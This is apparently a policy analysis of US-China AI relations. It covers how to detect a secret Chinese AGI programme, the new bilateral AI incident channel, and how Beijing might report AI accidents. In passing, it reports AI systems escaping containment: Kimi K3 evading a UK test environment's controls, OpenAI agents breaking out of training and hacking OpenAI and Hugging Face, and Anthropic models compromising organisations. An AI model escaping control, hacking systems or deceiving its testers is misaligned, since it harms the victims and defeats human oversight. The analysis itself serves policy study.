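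A secret project's researchers might be harder to hide than its computers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If several of the best researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba left their jobs and published nothing more, it could be a sign that they had joined a secret AI project.

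All these methods rely on finding large numbers of chips. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another Chinese approach to AGI, which supplements large models trained on data with AI agents that learn by interacting with the real world. Wuhan is testing this approach, and a nationwide rollout is planned. If such an approach needed far fewer chips, a search for huge data centres could miss it. The Wuhan trial is public and is not evidence of a secret one.

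### What a search that finds nothing shows

An unsuccessful search is only as informative as the search was thorough. If analysts never raise a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

chance after finding nothing = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here p is the chance an observer gave to a secret programme before the search, and d is the chance that the search would have found one if it existed. The table applies the formula to two invented starting points, 50% for a hawk and 10% for a cooperation advocate.

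| Chance that the search would have found a programme | Hawk, starting at 50% | Advocate, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

A weak search that finds nothing should barely change the hawk's view, since the hawk can fairly reply that nobody looked hard enough. If a strong search finds nothing, the hawk's estimate should fall to about the level at which the advocate started. A hawk who responds that the programme must be very well hidden is claiming that the search was weaker than it seemed, and should be able to say which method China defeated and how.

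Public knowledge in December 2026 is closer to the top row than the bottom one. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Their finding about China covers only its public behaviour, so it is weak evidence against a hidden race. American intelligence agencies may know much more, but they have not published an estimate of their chances of finding a secret cluster.

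Analysts could estimate how likely they are to find a secret data centre by using announced ones as a test. Whenever China or a Chinese company reveals a large data centre, analysts could check whether they had already found it and how long that had taken. If they had found nine of the last ten before the announcement, finding no secret site would be some evidence that none exists. Their detection rate for secret sites would be lower, because the owners of the ten had less reason to hide them.

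Using several detection methods helps less than it would if they were independent. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding the cluster would together find it 88% of the time. The real chance is lower because placing the chips in a known commercial data centre would hide them from satellites and also hide much of their power use.

Finding no secret project should therefore trouble hawks only if the search accounted for nearly all of China's advanced chips, covered known data centres as well as suspicious buildings, and lasted several years. The result would be even more persuasive if China had enough chips during those years to spare 100,000 for such a project. After that, hawks would need new evidence to keep warning of a secret race.

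### A discovery that would trouble cooperation advocates

The worst discovery for cooperation advocates would be a large state programme, hidden from the public and from China's own AI regulators, that was trying to build self-improving AI with nobody working on how to control that AI. If the programme had started before the latest American restrictions, advocates could not easily explain it as a reaction to them. It would also be close to the case that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside, in which a rival races whatever anyone else does.

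A large, secret programme would not by itself show that Chinese leaders were unconcerned about AI catastrophe. The Manhattan Project was a secret race, and its physicists still calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a hidden Chinese programme had a strong safety team with authority to stop a training run that looked dangerous, that would suggest its leaders feared both AI and the United States. Cooperation advocates would have to accept that China was racing, but they could still hold that its leaders worried about catastrophe, and they might find Beijing interested in a verified limit on both sides.

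Internal documents would be the most useful part of any discovery. If they showed that leaders had discussed losing control of AI and gone ahead without precautions, they would seriously weaken the priority claim but not the belief claim. If planners had never mentioned the danger, the belief claim would be weaker too, because officials writing in secret have no foreign audience to impress.

Smaller findings should change people's views less. One would expect either country to have a classified military model of modest size, or a lab that keeps its best model private. Even a secret cluster of 100,000 chips might be running existing models for the intelligence services rather than training new ones. Observers would need to know what the chips were doing before concluding that there was a race.

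### How Beijing might read American secrecy

Chinese analysts face the same problem when they assess the United States. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Both documents are public, and neither proves that a secret programme exists. But a Chinese official who read them and knew that the Pentagon runs commercial AI on classified networks could reasonably suspect one.

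That official would also see American labs warning of catastrophe while withholding evidence of their progress, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report. Americans can regard this as ordinary prudence, but in Beijing it could look as if the United States is preaching restraint while hiding its progress, much as hawks suspect China of doing.

Each government could treat the other's secrecy as proof of a race and start racing in response. This danger would be greatest if Chinese leaders saw a large American lead as Bauschard's "closing window". If China then began a hidden programme while still calling for restraint, it would really be racing covertly, but we still wouldn't know whether it would have done so without fearing an American programme.

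The two governments could reduce the guesswork by declaring how much computing power their secret AI programmes use, without revealing what the programmes do. Either could lie, and the figures would be hard to check at first. But if a government had made a declaration, the later discovery of 100,000 undeclared chips would show that it had deceived its rival, whereas today the same discovery would show only that it had kept a secret.

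## Chinese conduct in an AI incident

Officials can take months to prepare a declaration of computing power, but if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and began breaking into foreign networks, Beijing might have only a few hours to decide whom to tell and what to shut down. Observers could learn more about Beijing's priorities from those decisions than they have from years of speeches.

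### What a crisis can reveal

Chinese officials rushing to respond to an AI incident would have little time to stage a response for foreigners. Their options would also harm Chinese interests. Warning Washington would mean admitting a Chinese failure and perhaps revealing how capable the model was, and closing a leading lab would drive away customers and set back its research by months. Outsiders could see part of the response, because it is hard to hide that a popular model has gone offline or that a wave of attacks has stopped.

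The people making decisions in the first hours of an AI incident may be engineers, company managers or provincial officials who mainly fear blame and don't know what the Politburo would want. Silence on the first day would therefore show more about how Chinese institutions handle bad news than about what the leadership fears. Decisions made a week or two later, after top leaders had taken over, would be better evidence of the leadership's priorities.

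Beijing's most visible choice would be how soon to tell other governments. Observers should measure the delay from when officials learned of the incident, rather than when it occurred, because developers can be slow to notice one. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July 2026 and the company found out only later.

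Whether Beijing ordered a halt, either to the model or to the lab's work, would matter more for the priority claim, because a halt slows progress and a government can order one without telling foreigners anything. Taking a chatbot offline for a weekend would cause little delay, but stopping a lab's next training run until its engineers understood the failure could set the lab back months.

Beijing would also have to decide how much technical detail to share. Defenders abroad would need to know which systems the model had entered and how to recognise copies of it. But those details might reveal the model's design or help someone repeat the attack, so even a cooperative government would hold some back.

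If the accident happened at an American lab, the question would be whether Beijing exploited it. Beijing could offer help or stay quiet, or it could use the accident to promote Chinese models, copy any leaked tools, or urge its own labs on while the American one was stopped.

### The incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held official AI talks in May 2024 and then none before 2026, as Xiao notes. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement but gave no date or agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

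The first session was part of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and afterwards told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, so either side could later use the AI talks as leverage in a trade dispute.

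The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Dialogue | Already established | Agreed to establish it |
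| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The two texts use different names mostly for political reasons. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence", so the American text isn't limited to systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. The dates differ only slightly, but the Chinese text commits both sides to a particular month, so outsiders can check whether they meet it.

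Both texts leave out details the channel needs to work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not publicly said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Bessent has said that either side should be able to quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

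Chinese scholars had asked for much the same details before the summit. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed naming the responsible departments and specifying which incidents require notice. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. China Daily is a state newspaper and would probably not have printed these proposals if Beijing had objected to them, but the proposals don't show which government kept the details out of the final texts.

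Sun told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, but doesn't require strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. The reporters also pointed out that the plan gave private companies no role. This is a serious omission because a lab's engineers will usually be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

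China's agreement to the channel is weak evidence that it is concerned about catastrophe. The United States proposed the channel, and neither text obliges anyone to report anything. Even a government that cared only about its own power grid would want a warning if an American model was about to attack the grid.

### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one American official's account of the talks.

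If China confirmed the agreement, it would extend one that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement would cover a model that escapes from a civilian lab, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human or a machine had made a military decision. The Shenzhen agreement is therefore modest evidence that both leaders see a danger in automated warfare, but it does little to support the other two claims.

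As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without saying so. Neither government seems to have said that the incident channel is working or has been used. A missed meeting would be poor evidence against Beijing in particular, since either side could have caused the delay.

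Beijing had sounded more willing than Washington to cooperate on AI safety throughout the autumn. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that the countries should guard against risks and discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

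A cooperation advocate can fairly say that Beijing was not the obvious obstacle to rules on AI, but a hawk can answer that Beijing gives up little by supporting global rules while the American president is blocking them.

### Kimi K3 in a British test

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times cited this as a sign that Chinese models, like American ones, can evade controls on their behavior.

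Neither Moonshot nor Beijing seems to have made a prominent public response, though either may have contacted the institute privately. Their apparent public silence is weak evidence about Chinese openness, because the British had the model and outsiders did not depend on China to learn what had happened. Officials also can't halt every copy of a model once a lab has published its weights, as Moonshot often does.

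Later conduct would have been more informative. Moonshot could have explained how the model got out and what the company would change, and regulators could have required Moonshot's next model to pass a containment test before release. Moonshot did remove cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, but there is no public evidence that the British test was the reason.

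No Chinese lab appears to have reported a breakout from its own systems comparable to the incidents that summer in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own training and testing. The one Chinese case on the German Marshall Fund's list came from a foreign tester. A hawk can suspect that Chinese labs are hiding accidents, though an advocate can reply that they have fewer chips to run large teams of agents and may monitor the agents less closely.

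Both explanations are plausible for 2026, but the second will become less plausible as Chinese models improve. Kyle Chan estimates that the best ones are three to nine months behind American models. If he is right, they should reach the abilities behind the July breakouts by about April 2027. If Chinese labs have reported no accidents by the end of that year, they are probably hiding them or not looking for them. Not looking would also count against the priority claim if officials knew about it and did nothing.

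### Chinese lessons from American accidents

The largest American AI accident of the summer gave Beijing a chance to exploit a rival's failure. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to use them for defence.

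Hugging Face chose to use the model, whose weights were public. This was excellent publicity for Chinese AI, but it was not help from Beijing. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have also promoted open models on the grounds that defenders can inspect and adapt them. The argument has merit, and it also helps the developers sell their products.

Chinese officials and scholars drew different lessons. In a 13 September article, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers and called for much stronger AI security. According to The Straits Times' account, he wrote about what American models could do to China and did not mention Chinese models escaping control. His article is evidence that Chinese officials are concerned about AI-assisted hacking, but he hardly discusses loss of control.

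Ten days earlier, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had taken a more cooperative view, citing the growing number of accidents involving frontier AI as a reason for sustained talks between the two governments. She is a scholar and can't commit Beijing to anything, but the commerce ministry held its first AI talks with Washington later that month. Beijing could have refused to meet if it wanted only to exploit American embarrassment.

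Some Chinese commentary treated American concern as weakness. In July, state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Dulles had similarly dismissed Soviet troop cuts as a sign of weakness. If Chinese officials believed the commentary, they might read an American warning about an accident as a trick to slow China down.

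American comments could make Chinese officials equally reluctant to report accidents. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. She argued that dialogue shows the United States where Chinese AI succeeds and fails, and helps it understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to share little over the incident channel, no matter how worried they were about AI.

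### Emergency plans and reporting deadlines

China has done more to prepare for AI accidents at home than to report them abroad. The national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that require monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. This inference is reasonable, but the listing does not show how much money or attention the problem receives.

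A guide that the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025 gives more detail. It sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and describes what a company should do before, during and after one. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The guide also recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Like TC260's safety framework, it is only guidance.

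The binding deadlines come from cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to incidents in the top three of four severity levels, including leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

| Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Further step for the two highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour, to their supervising department and the police | The department tells national authorities within 30 minutes |
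| Central party and government bodies | 2 hours, to their own cybersecurity office | The office tells the national internet regulator within 1 hour |
| Other network operators | 4 hours, to the provincial internet regulator | The provincial regulator tells the national one within 1 hour |

An AI lab would normally fall into the last row, so national officials should know about a major incident within five hours of the lab discovering it. If a Chinese model did serious damage abroad and Beijing waited two weeks to warn anyone, its officials could not easily say that they had only just heard, unless the lab had been slow to notice the problem or had broken the rules.

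These rules were written for damage to networks and data. A model that broke into a bank would probably trigger them, but one that deceived its testers and harmed nobody outside the lab probably would not. They also do not require anyone to tell foreign governments.

Another set of rules makes it harder for Chinese companies to warn foreign organisations directly. Since September 2021, China has barred people from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations, except the product's maker. Companies must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Later that year, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the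 flaw to the ministry as well.

Suppose a Chinese lab's model escaped and used an unknown software flaw to break into foreign hospitals' computers. The lab could warn the software's maker, but it would risk punishment if it gave the hospitals the details. It would have to warn them through the government, which might want to keep the flaw for its own hackers. Letting labs warn foreign victims directly during AI emergencies would be a better sign of Beijing's concern than another speech, because Beijing would give up some control over valuable intelligence.

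China's handling of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows that its regulators can act quickly at home. The agent spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, and central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues report that an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and to shut it down as soon as they found a problem.

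The regulators mainly cited data security, and restricting OpenClaw in state offices did not slow any Chinese frontier lab. But the restrictions show that Beijing can interrupt the use of a popular AI system when it wants to. A hawk can argue that if a domestic model caused worse trouble, Beijing would have no technical excuse for not acting.

### SARS, COVID-19 and unanswered calls

Hawks who expect China to conceal an AI accident can point to two epidemics. The first known cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than officials admitted. The government then raised its count for the city from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed the health minister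 and the city's mayor.

China responded by building a national online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly, but the system did not prevent a similar failure in Wuhan in December 2019. Police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January for warning colleagues about a new illness. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by then, but nobody published it until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. They did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

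On 23 January 2020, only three days after publicly confirming that the virus spread between people, the government closed Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. The closure was among the most expensive public health measures any country had taken, and it is hard to reconcile with indifference to the disease. Much of the earlier concealment came from officials who feared blame, panic or political embarrassment, and some of them may not yet have understood how serious the illness was.

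The Soviet Union behaved similarly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. It evacuated Pripyat, a nearby town of almost 50,000 people, on 27 April, but told the world about the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Soviet officials plainly feared the reactor while they were hiding the accident.

These cases show that a government can be afraid and still keep a disaster secret, so early concealment is poor evidence against the claim that Chinese leaders are concerned about AI catastrophe. But foreign governments needed warnings in the first days, and both states withheld those warnings when nobody could force them to speak. Beijing would probably also be late to use an AI incident channel, even if its leaders were frightened.

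Officials might delay reporting an AI incident for longer than they delayed reporting a virus. An epidemic fills hospitals and crosses borders whatever officials report, and radiation reaches foreign detectors. A lab could contain an escaped model, delete the logs and leave no trace that outsiders could find. Officials might also find it harder to tell when an AI accident had become dangerous, and they tend to put off reporting bad news while they are unsure of it.

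A separate problem is that China has sometimes not taken US calls during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Lim and Kok recall that American officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

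In both cases China was angry at an American act and showed it by refusing to talk. China had also suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. This pattern is consistent with real fear of war, since a government may think answering at once would reward the other side. But it makes crises harder to manage, because a channel is most useful when relations are at their worst.

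ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, and describes the Chinese statement as short on details. China would pass a modest test of its concern if it kept answering the AI channel during the next quarrel over Taiwan or chip controls, because it would be treating AI accidents as too dangerous to use for leverage. Regular test calls would let both governments check that the channel is still being answered before an emergency.

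### Four possible outcomes

Each camp could reconcile almost any Chinese response with its existing views. The table shows how each would probably interpret China's response if a serious incident started in a Chinese lab.

| Outcome | Effect on the three claims | A hawk's reading | An advocate's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Counts against reliability and leaves belief open | Beijing puts its image before other people's safety | Local officials hid it, or Beijing feared sanctions |
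| Late disclosure | Slight support for belief | Beijing admitted what it could no longer hide | Officials needed time to find out what had happened |
| Prompt notice | Supports belief, and also reliability if the incident was otherwise invisible | Beijing feared that Washington would mistake the accident for an attack | Beijing wanted to limit the harm |
| Joint response | Supports belief, and also priority if China halts work or gives up secrets | Beijing had no choice, and used the contact to study American defences | Shared danger is enough to make cooperation work |

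Concealment should worry cooperation advocates most if it continued after national leaders knew the facts. Advocates could blame a provincial office for the first few days, and the five-hour reporting chain gives a rough idea of when that explanation would stop being plausible. Hawks should still ask what Beijing did about the model while the incident was still secret.

China's record suggests that it would disclose an AI incident late, so late disclosure should change few minds. It would be more informative if Beijing then published a full account and punished the people who had delayed the disclosure. Beijing dismissed senior officials after SARS, but it resisted outside inquiries into the early weeks of COVID-19. Punishing a lab's engineers for the accident itself, however, would discourage other labs from reporting accidents.

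If China promptly notified the United States of an AI incident, hawks could plausibly attribute the notice to self-interest. If a Chinese model were attacking American hospitals, Beijing would want Washington to know that it had not ordered the attack, whether or not it cared about the patients. Self-interest would be much harder to cite if China reported an accident that stayed inside a Chinese lab and that nobody abroad could have detected, since the report would embarrass China and bring it little immediate benefit. Such a report would be good evidence for the belief claim and some of the best available for the reliability claim.

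A joint response would be evidence that China prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe only if China gave up something important. Chinese officials could join a video call and exchange assurances without giving up anything, but they would sacrifice both progress and secrets if they stopped the lab's training runs and shared enough technical detail for American engineers to find every copy of the model. Even then, cooperation during an emergency would not show that China would accept lasting limits afterward.

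Halting a model after an accident can be better evidence that Beijing would give up some AI progress for safety than telling Washington about the accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance Beijing would make that trade. A government that would make it might promptly report an accident to Washington 30% of the time and halt the model until it was safe 80% of the time. A government that would not might promptly report 15% of the time and halt the model 30% of the time. If the two decisions are independent for each kind of government, the observer's estimate would change as follows.

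| | Halts the model | Keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
| Gives prompt notice | 84% | 36% |
| Conceals the accident | 69% | 19% |

On these numbers, the observer should be more confident in the priority claim if Beijing hid the accident and stopped the model than if it told Washington and did not stop it. The reverse would be true of the reliability claim, because a foreign government needs to hear about an accident in time to protect itself. Outsiders might learn of a secret halt only months later, from a leak or an official inquiry, so anyone who judged Beijing by its silence in the first week should be prepared to change their mind.
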